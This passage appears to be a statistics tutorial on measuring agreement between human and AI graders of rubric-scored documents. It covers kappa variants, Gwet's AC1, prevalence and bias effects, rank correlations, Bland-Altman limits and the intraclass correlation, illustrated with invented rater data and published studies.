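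*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI graders on medical material. Thirteen of those studies reported a rate of agreement with experts. The rates ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

These figures are a poor guide to which graders are best. The 0.66 comes from a task with four possible labels, where random choices would match 25% of the time if the labels were equally common. A grader with two options would match 50% of the time by guessing, and more if one option dominated. Agreement was 0.89 for checking 13,290 factual statements against patient records and 0.73 for judging mental-health counselling, but these tasks differ in subjectivity and in their mix of verdicts. Agreement also depends on the standard used. Li and colleagues cite the study by Chen and colleagues as a warning, and that study's figure for agreement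 with the majority would fall well below Li and colleagues' range.

Two nearly equal percentages from yes/no rubrics can reflect different levels of agreement relative to chance. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, an AI grader agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 rubric verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), another AI grader agreed with human annotations on 89.3% of 664 rubric items. These percentages don't show how often the raters said "met", which affects how much they would agree by chance. The published kappas, 0.69 and 0.76, imply that chance agreement was about 66% in the first study and 55% in the second. The second grader therefore did better relative to chance, despite its slightly lower percentage.

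Comparisons within one study are more informative because the mix of verdicts is similar. The two human reviewers in *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of the 200 verdicts and disagreed on the other 11. The AI grader disagreed with one reviewer on 21 verdicts and with the other on 26, about twice as many. The gap was smaller in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people judged whether chatbot responses violated a rubric. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with the AI grader 86.7% of the time.

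Percent agreement also doesn't show the direction of the conflicts. In *BLUEX v2*, the AI grader's most common error was to pass an item that the people had failed. R1 and R2's conflicts split almost evenly, 17 to 16. If R2 had been the more lenient rater in all 33, percent agreement would still be 72.5%, but R2's totals would average 5.5 points higher than R1's.

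## Kappa: correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each rater kept their own overall rate of "met" verdicts but scored independently of the other. We could simulate this in the invented data by randomly shuffling R2's 120 verdicts before pairing them with R1's. R2 would still have 82 "met" verdicts, but they would fall on random items, so any matches with R1 would be due to chance.

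### Calculating Cohen's kappa

R1 marked 83 of the 120 items "met" and R2 marked 82. If their verdicts were independent, both would mark an item "met" with probability 83/120 × 82/120 = 0.4726, and both would mark it "not met" with probability 37/120 × 38/120 = 0.0976. Adding these gives

chance agreement = 0.4726 + 0.0976 = 0.570

R1 and R2 actually agreed on 0.725 of the items, which is 0.155 above chance. Perfect agreement would have been 0.430 above chance. Kappa is the share of this possible improvement that they achieved:

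kappa = (0.725 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) = 0.155 / 0.430 = 0.36

The same calculation works with counts:

| Outcome | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 66 | 56.7 |
| Only R1 "met" | 17 | 26.3 |
| Only R2 "met" | 16 | 25.3 |
| Neither | 21 | 11.7 |

Two independent raters with the same rates as R1 and R2 would have 51.6 conflicts on average. R1 and R2 had 33, or 64% as many, so kappa is also 1 − 33/51.6 = 0.36.

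Kappa is 1 when raters agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. A kappa of 0.36 doesn't mean the raters matched on 36% of the items or guessed on the other 64%. Chance agreement is only a baseline and doesn't imply guessing, because careful raters can also produce independent verdicts, for example if they respond to different things in the documents.

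### Ordered scores, several raters and missing scores

Cohen's kappa counts every conflict equally. This suits yes/no verdicts, but on an ordered scale a conflict between "satisfied" and "partially satisfied" is less serious than one between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". Weighted kappa takes this into account. A common choice is quadratic weights:

weight = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here i and j are the positions of the two scores on the scale, and k is the number of possible scores. On a three-way scale, a conflict between neighbouring scores has a weight of 1/4, and a conflict between the two ends has a weight of 1. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total weight of the observed conflicts to the total weight expected by chance.

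Suppose raters A and B score 100 items on this scale and agree on 60, as do raters C and D. Each rater gives the three scores 30, 40 and 30 times, respectively, so ordinary kappa is 0.39 for both pairs. A and B's 40 disagreements are all between neighbouring scores and have a total weight of 10. C and D's are all between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" and have a total weight of 40. The total weight expected by chance is 30 for either pair, so weighted kappa is 1 − 10/30 = 0.67 for A and B but 1 − 40/30 = −0.33 for C and D.

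Kappa also depends on the choice of weights. With linear weights, which grow in proportion to the distance between the scores, A and B's kappa would be 0.52 instead of 0.67. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the weights.

Weighted kappas are also not comparable with ordinary ones. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash score 100 chatbot conversations and compared its scores with reference labels. On factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, it matched the labels 87% of the time, and ordinary kappa was 0.64. On naturalness, one of four criteria scored on an ordered scale, quadratic kappa was higher, at 0.72, even though exact agreement was no more than 58% on any of the four. Most of the grader's errors on those criteria were a single step, which quadratic weights penalise lightly.

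Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out how to calculate Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters. It uses average pairwise agreement and takes chance agreement from the raters' combined rates. Suppose three raters score ten items. All three pass six items and fail one, two of the three pass two items, and only one rater passes the last item. Of the 30 pairs of verdicts, 24 match, so observed agreement is 0.80. The raters gave 23 "met" verdicts out of 30, so chance agreement is (23/30)² + (7/30)² = 0.642, and

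Fleiss' kappa = (0.80 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.44

As Artstein and Poesio explain, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi is an older coefficient that estimates chance agreement from the two raters' combined rate instead of their separate rates. R1 and R2 have almost the same rate, so Scott's pi for their verdicts is also 0.36. Because Fleiss' kappa uses a combined rate, it is suitable when different people score different documents, as long as every item gets the same number of verdicts.

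Krippendorff's alpha also allows the number of verdicts to vary. Its formula uses disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two verdicts in the data set. For R1 and R2, Dₒ is 33/120 = 0.275. Of their 240 verdicts, 165 are "met" and 75 are "not met", so Dₑ, the probability that two verdicts drawn at random differ, is 0.431. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.275/0.431 = 0.36.

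If a third rater scored only D1 and D2, those verdicts would add pairs for these two documents and leave the other four unchanged. An item with a single verdict forms no pairs, so it drops out of the calculation. On numeric scales, alpha usually measures disagreement by the squared difference, so a 4 against a 7 counts nine times as much as a 4 against a 5. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of research answers, reports alphas of 0.53 for experts' verdicts on whether an answer states a claim and 0.49 for a three-way label.

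### Why kappa falls when one verdict dominates

Kappa can differ greatly between two sets of verdicts with the same percent agreement. Take two invented sets of 100 pairs of verdicts:

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 40 | 80 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| Only one rater "met" | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

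In the skewed set, each rater marks 90 items "met" and fails ten, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. The raters agree on 80%, slightly less than chance, because they never fail the same item.

Each disagreement also lowers kappa more in the skewed set, where chance agreement is only 18 percentage points below perfect agreement, compared with 50 in the balanced set. Each percentage point of disagreement therefore lowers kappa by 1/18 = 0.056 in the skewed set and by 1/50 = 0.02 in the balanced set. With 20 points of disagreement, kappa is −0.11 in the skewed set and 0.60 in the balanced set.

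*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* demonstrates this prevalence effect with data from a published study in which two examiners gave yes/no ratings of 60 eyes. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), of which both rated 52 "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. The paper also presents an altered version of the data, in which the matches are split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no". Agreement is still 88%, but kappa is 0.77.

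Prevalence is one reason, though not the only one, that similar agreement can come with different kappas. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of an AI agent on medical records, experts agreed on 75.0% of one group of answers, with a kappa of 0.34. The paper attributes the low kappa to the high share of "False" answers (72.5%). If "True" and "False" had been equally common, 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50, so the imbalance lowered kappa by about 0.16.

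In another group of answers from the same study, agreement was almost the same (74.6%), but kappa was 0.60. This implies chance agreement of only about 37%, which suggests that many of the questions had more than two possible answers.

The prevalence effect is most extreme when both raters give every document the same score on an item. Observed and chance agreement are then both 1, so kappa is undefined (0/0). If only one rater gives every document the same score, kappa is 0 however often the raters match. For example, if R1 passes all of 100 documents on an item and R2 passes 99, observed and chance agreement are both 0.99, so kappa is 0.

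Both cases occur in *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, which tested a checklist for describing people's accounts of recovery. When coders repeated their coding, they matched their earlier results perfectly on several items, and kappa was undefined for those items. On an item about visual difficulties, they matched their earlier results 98.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.00.

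Rubric items about headings or grammar can easily produce such cases. Replacing an undefined kappa with 0 would treat perfect agreement as no better than chance. Replacing it with 1 would suggest that the raters had shown they could agree on difficult cases, although no document gave them a reason to disagree. Moons and Vandervieren describe a correction that sets chance agreement to zero when everyone always chooses the same category, but the item then counts as full agreement, which has the same drawback. Reporting kappa as undefined, together with the raw counts, avoids these problems. Pooling the verdicts from many items usually gives a kappa that can be calculated.

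### Why unequal rates raise kappa

Kappa also depends on whether the raters are equally strict. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two sets of 100 pairs in which the raters agree on 60:

| | Similar rates | Different rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 45 | 25 |
| Only rater A "met" | 15 | 35 |
| Only rater B "met" | 25 | 5 |
| Neither | 15 | 35 |
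| A's and B's rates of "met" | 60% and 70% | 60% and 30% |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The two raters who say "met" at very different rates have twice the kappa of the two with similar rates. If one rater usually says "met" and the other usually says "not met", they will agree less often by chance, so 60% agreement is further above the level expected by chance.

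A rearranged formula separates this effect from the effect of prevalence. For yes/no verdicts,

chance agreement = (1 + P² − B²) / 2

P is the share of items that both raters passed minus the share that both failed. B is the share that only rater A passed minus the share that only rater B passed. Shankar and Bangdiwala call these the prevalence index and the bias index. Moving P away from zero raises chance agreement and lowers kappa, and moving B away from zero has the opposite effect. For R1 and R2, P is 0.375 and B is 0.008, so nearly all of the difference between their chance agreement and 50% comes from the imbalance between passes and fails.

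Shankar and Bangdiwala's two sets differ in both respects. P is 0.30 in the set where the raters have similar rates and −0.10 in the set where their rates differ, so the second set is also closer to an even split. Scott's pi, which uses the raters' combined rate, rises from 0.12 to 0.19, so about half of the rise in Cohen's kappa would have happened without the difference in strictness.

An example in Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, is cleaner because P stays the same. Two people label 100 uses of the word "okay" as either accepting something or merely acknowledging it, and they agree on 65. If they choose "accept" 55 and 60 times, kappa is 0.29. If they choose it 75 and 40 times, kappa is 0.36. Scott's pi is 0.28 both times. (Di Eugenio and Glass print kappas of 0.27 and 0.418, which don't follow from their own counts.)

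Kappa is higher when the labellers choose "accept" 75 and 40 times, which makes some sense. In all 35 conflicts, the same labeller says "accept" and the other says "acknowledge". They may see the same differences between the examples but draw the line in different places, which a clearer definition could fix. When they choose "accept" 55 and 60 times, the conflicts go both ways, 15 and 20, and moving one labeller's line would not resolve them. But both cases have 35 conflicts, so the higher kappa does not mean better agreement for anyone who needs the same verdict from either labeller.

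Cohen's kappa is never lower than Scott's pi, and the two are equal when the raters' rates are identical. The difference is usually small. In another of Di Eugenio and Glass's examples, kappa is 0.672 and pi is 0.663. Even this gap could affect a study's conclusion, because many researchers in computational linguistics have used 0.67 as a cut-off, and the two figures fall on either side of it.

### The dispute over low kappas

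In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) note that almost all experts want to correct percent agreement for chance but disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, and even about whether the estimate should depend on the number of categories, the mix of verdicts or the difficulty of the task.

Critics of kappa call the effects of prevalence and unequal rates paradoxes. They think raters who agree 80% or 90% of the time should not get a coefficient near zero. They have proposed several replacements, two of which are especially common.

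Prevalence-adjusted kappa fixes chance agreement at 50% for yes/no verdicts, which gives

prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

It is 0.60 for any set with 80% agreement. Prevalence therefore does not affect it, but it is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information about the raters.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from the combined share of "met" verdicts, q:

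AC1 = (agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the verdicts, as if raters assigned every verdict at random. Raters know the answer to many items and guess only on some. For yes/no verdicts, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is never above 0.50, and it shrinks as the split between yes and no becomes more uneven. In the skewed set, q is 0.90, so chance agreement is 0.18 instead of kappa's 0.82, and AC1 is 0.76.

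The next table keeps agreement at 80%, with equal rates for the two raters, and changes only the share of "met" verdicts:

| Share marked "met" | Cohen's kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The three coefficients are nearly equal when the verdicts are close to balanced. For example, the coders in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) agreed on 87.5% of their yes/no labels for news articles. About 61% of the articles were in the positive class, and the coefficients were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76. The choice of coefficient matters when one verdict dominates, because kappa then falls while AC1 rises.

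#### The case against kappa

One of Shankar and Bangdiwala's simulations gives the critics a good argument. In it, each rater correctly judges 95% of the items that the documents truly meet and 95% of those they don't. If the raters' errors are independent, the raters agree on 90.5% of items regardless of prevalence. But kappa is 0.81 if the documents truly meet half of the items and only 0.45 if they meet 95% of them, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. AC1 changes much less, from 0.81 to 0.89.

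Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, make a similar case with real ratings. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. Their ratings of whether a trial was of good quality were fairly balanced, with 87% agreement, a kappa of 0.74 and an AC1 of 0.75. For whether a trial had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues report that the effect appears in their simulated curves once prevalence passes 60%, and they suggest AC1 might always be the better choice.

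The reported raw agreement on individuals and communities is 84.2%, which is lower than the AC1 of 0.88. Correcting agreement for chance never raises it, so AC1 must have been calculated from a different agreement figure. The 84.2% matches the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57). Average agreement between pairs of evaluators works out to 89.5%.

#### The case for kappa

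Defenders of kappa reply that a low value is correct, because raters who pass nearly everything have not shown that they can tell documents apart. Moons and Vandervieren cite Kraemer and colleagues, who answered Gwet by pointing out that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are very similar. The reliability formula likewise depends on variation among the documents.

Zec and colleagues' data support this reply. The three evaluators labelled 4, 0 and 6 trials as "community", and the published figures imply that only one trial received this label from two evaluators. A reader looking for the community trials could not have relied on any of the three. The kappa of 0.04 reflects this, while the AC1 of 0.88 mostly reflects how many trials everyone labelled "individual".

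The evaluators also classified the design of each trial, with a kappa of 0.23 and an AC1 of 0.78. Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one, so AC1 was high even though the evaluators were not qualified to make this judgment.

The drop in kappa from 0.81 to 0.45 in Shankar and Bangdiwala's simulation is a reasonable warning, even though the raters' overall accuracy is unchanged. Their "not met" verdicts are correct 95% of the time when the documents truly meet half of the items, but only half the time when the documents meet 95% of them. So few items are unmet in the second case that wrong "not met" verdicts are as common as correct ones. A researcher using these verdicts to find a report's weaknesses would be wrong about half of them.

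#### AC1 on the running example

The first five documents in the invented data are a useful test because the raters' pooled verdicts are statistically independent. R1 and R2 each marked 80 of the 100 items "met". If they had done so independently, we would expect them to agree that 64 items were met and 4 were not, and each rater to mark "met" 16 items that the other did not. The actual counts match these exactly.

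Agreement is 68%, chance agreement is also 68%, and kappa is 0. The 0.36 for all six documents therefore depends entirely on D6. For the same five documents, prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.36 and AC1 is

(0.68 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.53

R2 failed 4 of the 20 items that R1 failed and 16 of the 80 that R1 passed, which is 20% in both cases. Knowing whether R1 failed an item therefore doesn't help predict whether R2 failed it, yet AC1 is 0.53, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of moderately consistent judgment.

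This doesn't prove that the raters were guessing. Perhaps the five documents meet every item, and each rater carelessly marked 20 items "not met". Each rater would be right 80% of the time, and we would expect the same table as if both had marked 80% of items "met" without reading the documents. No coefficient can distinguish these explanations, because every coefficient is calculated from the table's four counts.

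As the critics argue, then, a kappa of 0 doesn't show that raters are inaccurate, but the defenders are right that the verdicts provide no evidence that the raters can recognise failures. Testing whether they can requires different documents. Researchers could add reports that vary more in quality, or remove required content from some reports and check whether both raters notice.

#### Choosing between the coefficients

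The choice of coefficient can also change which judgments look least reliable. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI and radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, fractures had the lowest kappa, 0.39, while pneumonia had the lowest AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa. A team deciding which rubric item to rewrite could likewise pick a different one depending on the coefficient. The paper argues that adjusting for prevalence discards useful information, because the adjustment assumes that half of all patients have each disease.

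Another weakness of prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1 is that they can rise when the form offers an option nobody uses. Artstein and Poesio make this point about the general version of prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at 1/k for k options. Suppose R1 and R2's form had also offered "partially met" and neither had ever chosen it. Prevalence-adjusted kappa would rise from 0.45 to 0.59. AC1 would rise from 0.52 to 0.65 if the calculation counted the third option. Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.36.

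Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, B, which Bangdiwala developed. For each category, it uses the square of the number of items both raters put there and the product of the two raters' totals. B is the sum of the squares divided by the sum of the products. When two raters both pass 90 items, never fail the same one, and have five conflicts in each direction, B is 0.895 and kappa is −0.05. However, B is not zero when agreement is at chance level, so it doesn't show whether raters agree more than they would by chance. If the verdicts split evenly, with 25 items in each of the four cells, as coin-flipping would produce, B is 0.25. For D1 to D5, B is 0.60.

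For rubric scores, kappa is generally the more useful supplement to percent agreement, because researchers usually want to distinguish good documents from bad ones or find weaknesses in them. Raters who pass nearly everything can have a high AC1, so AC1 on its own can make them look discerning. This explains how the five readers who checked the DualGraph grader could have an AC1 of 0.95 and a Fleiss' kappa barely above zero. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that AC1 values are not comparable with kappas, so the verbal labels that researchers attach to kappa don't apply to AC1.

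Di Eugenio and Glass suggest reporting Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and 2 × agreement − 1 together. For R1 and R2, these are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.45. The match between kappa and pi indicates that the raters were about equally strict, and the gap between 0.36 and 0.45 indicates that one verdict was more common than the other.

### Agreement and kappa in recent studies

When a study reports both agreement and kappa, readers can work out the chance agreement from

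chance agreement = (agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Two recent studies report both figures. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked experts which of two research reports they preferred. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked three people whether one version of a scientific sentence claimed more than the evidence justified. The table compares these results with those of R1 and R2 and of Rao and Callison-Burch's two AI graders on ResearcherBench:

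| Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 (invented data) | 72.5% | 0.36 | 57% |
| Lv and colleagues, preferences between reports | 71.4% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, rubric items | 78.5% | 0.53 | 54% |
| Chen and colleagues, scientific sentences | 85.2% | 0.78 | 34% |

The figures for Lv and colleagues and for Chen, Chen and colleagues are Fleiss' kappas. The average Cohen's kappa for pairs of Lv and colleagues' experts was almost the same, at 0.41.

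Lv and colleagues' design avoids the prevalence effect. The experts had to choose one of two reports, and a computer randomised which report appeared as "Report 1", so neither answer should dominate. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and the observed agreement of 0.714 gives a kappa close to 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.43. This makes the kappa easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how well the experts would agree on a rubric, because they gave only an overall preference.

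Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which probably lowered agreement because the experts seldom had an obviously bad report to reject. But the researchers also reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4 and sent rejected pairs to new annotators, which may have raised the overall kappa. Kappa varied by subject, from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

Rao and Callison-Burch's AI graders agreed more often than Lv and colleagues' experts and had a higher kappa. The graders were checking specific yes/no criteria, which is easier to do consistently than weighing two good reports as a whole, so their higher agreement doesn't make them better judges of research reports. Their implied chance agreement of 54% indicates that their verdicts were only mildly skewed, so prevalence had little effect on their kappa.

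Chen, Chen and colleagues' annotators had three possible answers and used them fairly evenly, so chance agreement was only 34%. They agreed less than seven percentage points more often than the AI graders, but their kappa was 0.25 higher. Part of the difference in kappa comes from the larger number of options. If their chance agreement had been 54%, like the AI graders', 85.2% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68 instead of 0.78.

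## Spearman correlation: comparing document totals

Percent agreement and kappa compare verdicts item by item. Someone choosing the best of six reports may only care whether another rater would put the reports in the same order. Spearman correlation measures how closely two raters' orders match. It is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

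### Calculating Spearman correlation

To calculate it, we rank each rater's document totals from lowest to highest and compare the ranks:

| Document | R1 total | R2 total | R1 rank | R2 rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 14 | 15 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| D2 | 15 | 18 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| D3 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D4 | 17 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| D5 | 18 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
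| D6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20. For n documents with rank differences d,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 20)/(6 × 35) = 0.43

Like kappa, the formula compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If R2 had put the six documents in a random order, the squared differences would have added up to 35 on average. They actually add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 20/35 = 0.43.

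Squaring gives large rank differences more weight. R1 ranks D2 fourth and R2 ranks it first, while R1 ranks D4 second and R2 ranks it fifth. Each document therefore has a difference of three ranks, and together they contribute 18 of the 20.

### Tied totals

Ties are common on short rubrics. Five yes/no items with equal weights allow only six totals, from 0 to 5, so any set of seven documents must include a tie. Tied documents each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose rater A gives four reports 15, 15, 16 and 16, and rater B gives them 15, 16, 15 and 16. For each rater, the two reports with 15 occupy ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and the two with 16 each get 3.5.

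The formula above is exact only when neither rater gives two documents the same total. For these four reports it gives 0.20, but the correct value is 0. Statistical software avoids this error by applying Pearson correlation, described below, to the ranks. If a rater gives every document the same total, Spearman correlation is undefined because there is no order to compare.

The number of ties depends on how the scores are distributed as well as the length of the scale. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes human scores for a set of machine-written news summaries. Three people scored each summary from 1 to 5, so its average score could take 13 values. The share of ties was 10% for coherence but 67% for consistency, where most summaries scored near the top.

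AI graders produce many ties too. When GPT-4 Turbo scored each text once, the average share of ties was 45% on a scale from 1 to 5 and 22% on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging ten scores per text on the five-point scale reduced the share to 18%.

### Pearson and Kendall correlations

Pearson correlation uses the totals themselves instead of their ranks:

Pearson correlation = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

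Here x and y are the two raters' totals for a document, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 when the points on a plot of one rater's totals against the other's fall exactly on a rising straight line. For R1 and R2,

Pearson correlation = 151.7 / √(150.8 × 173.3) = 0.94

This is more than twice the Spearman correlation, mainly because both raters score D6 more than ten points below their averages. Spearman correlation uses only D6's rank, which is last for both raters.

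Kendall correlation compares documents two at a time. Six documents form 15 pairs. R1 and R2 put 10 of the pairs in the same order and 5 in the opposite order, so Kendall correlation is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. This makes it the easiest of the three to interpret. If we pick two of the documents at random, the raters will agree on which is better two times in three. With ties, the usual version is

Kendall's tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

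C is the number of pairs that the two raters put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, T₁ is the number tied only for one rater, and T₂ is the number tied only for the other.

Kendall correlations are often closer to zero than Spearman correlations for the same data, as they are here. So a Kendall value of 0.5 in one study and a Spearman value of 0.6 in another don't show that raters agreed better in the second study.

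### When order is the right question

Spearman correlation suits decisions that depend only on order, such as choosing between drafts or ranking systems. R1 and R2 would both discard D6, but R1 would choose D5 as the best report and R2 would choose D2. Their correlation of 0.43 is low enough to suggest that the choice of best report depends on the rater.

Researchers also have to choose whether to correlate scores across all the documents, across the documents written for one prompt, or across the average scores of whole systems. This choice can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Averaged over Gao and colleagues' data sets, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and human scores was 0.92 for system averages but 0.35 for different texts by the same system. As with *LifeSearch*, the high correlation between system averages is weak evidence of agreement on single texts.

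Correlations between system averages are also less stable, because a study usually covers few systems. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic text-scoring methods using 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient. They repeatedly split the data in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.77 when they used Pearson correlation across all texts, but 0.49 when they used Spearman correlation across system averages. Their data sets covered between 5 and 16 systems each, so a change in one system's position could alter the result considerably.

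Agreement on the order of documents is not enough when the scores themselves matter. Suppose R1's totals for D1 to D5 run from 14 to 18, and a third rater, R3, gives each document exactly five points less, so R3's totals run from 9 to 13. All three correlations are 1, but the reports meet 80% of the rubric on average according to R1 and 55% according to R3. With a pass mark of 15, R1 passes four of the five, but R3 passes none.

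A rater can also compress the scale. If R1 gives four reports 4, 8, 12 and 16 and another rater gives them 12, 14, 16 and 18, every correlation is again 1. The second rater scores the worst report eight points higher than R1 does, but the best report only two points higher.

### When the documents are similar

Spearman correlation can also be low when the raters' totals are close. The four tied reports above had a correlation of 0, although the two raters never differed by more than one point. Here are the same differences applied to reports of more varied quality:

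| | Rater A's totals | Rater B's totals | Differences | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reports | 15, 15, 16, 16 | 15, 16, 15, 16 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| Varied reports | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 4, 9, 11, 16 | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 1 |

The raters are equally close in both rows, but a one-point difference can reorder reports only if their totals are about one point apart. A low correlation can therefore occur because the raters disagree a lot or because the documents are too similar for anyone to rank reliably.

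Spearman correlation also can't reveal conflicts that cancel in the totals, like the six on D3. For those, researchers need the item-level statistics.

### How far apart the totals are

The simplest remedy is to report the differences between the totals. Subtracting R2's totals from R1's gives −1, −3, 0, 3, 1 and 1. The mean difference is 0.17 points, so neither rater is noticeably stricter. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the minus signs, is 1.5 points. Both are needed because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving a mean difference near zero.

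An average also doesn't show how large the differences can get. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), the medical statisticians Bland and Altman called the use of correlation to compare two measurement techniques misleading. They proposed using the mean and standard deviation of the differences instead. Their limits of agreement are

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

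For R1 and R2, the standard deviation of the differences is 2.04, so the limits are 0.17 ± 4.00, or about −3.8 to 4.2. If the differences are normally distributed, R1's total should be between 3.8 points below and 4.2 points above R2's for about 95% of future reports. The acceptable range depends on how the totals will be used, and *Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement*, which compares devices for measuring breathing rate, recommends setting it in advance. A research group that treats a two-point gap between reports as meaningful should not rely on a single total from either rater.

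With so few documents, each limit is uncertain by about 3.7 points in either direction, according to the formula in *Psychometric Properties of the Japanese Version of the Motor Activity Log*.

The calculation also assumes that the average difference and the spread of the differences are the same for good and bad documents, as *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains. This is often false for rubric totals. If two raters both fail a truncated report on nearly every item, their totals can't differ by much, and on a 20-item rubric, R1 can't give 22 to a report that R2 gives 18.

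Bland and Altman's plot is a good check. It shows the difference between each document's two totals on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. A constant difference in strictness appears as a level band of points above or below zero, while the rater who compressed the scale would produce a clear slope.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) combines order and distance in one figure. It estimates reliability, the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between documents. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe two versions that treat strictness differently:

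absolute-agreement ICC = σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_r + σ²_e)

consistency ICC = σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_e)

Here σ²_d is the variance between documents, σ²_r is the variance in raters' overall strictness, and σ²_e is the remaining error. Differences in strictness count as error only in the absolute-agreement version.

To estimate it from n documents and k raters, we need three quantities called mean squares:

- MS_D, for documents, is k times the variance of the documents' average totals. For R1 and R2, it is 2 × 31.375 = 62.75.
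- MS_R, for raters, is n times the variance of the raters' averages, which is 0.08.
- MS_E, for error, is half the variance of the differences when there are two raters. Here it is 4.17/2 = 2.08.

The estimate is then

absolute-agreement ICC = (MS_D − MS_E) / (MS_D + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

= 60.67 / (62.75 + 2.08 − 0.67) = 0.95

Leaving out the last term of the denominator gives the consistency ICC, which is 0.94. (It is normally the higher of the two. It is slightly lower here because R1 and R2 have such similar averages that the estimated variance in strictness falls just below zero.)

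The next table compares R1 and R2 with R1 and the stricter R3:

| Measure | R1 and R2, all six documents | R1 and R3, D1 to D5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | 0.17 | 5.00 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Limits of agreement | −3.8 to 4.2 | 5.0 to 5.0 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.95 | 0.17 |

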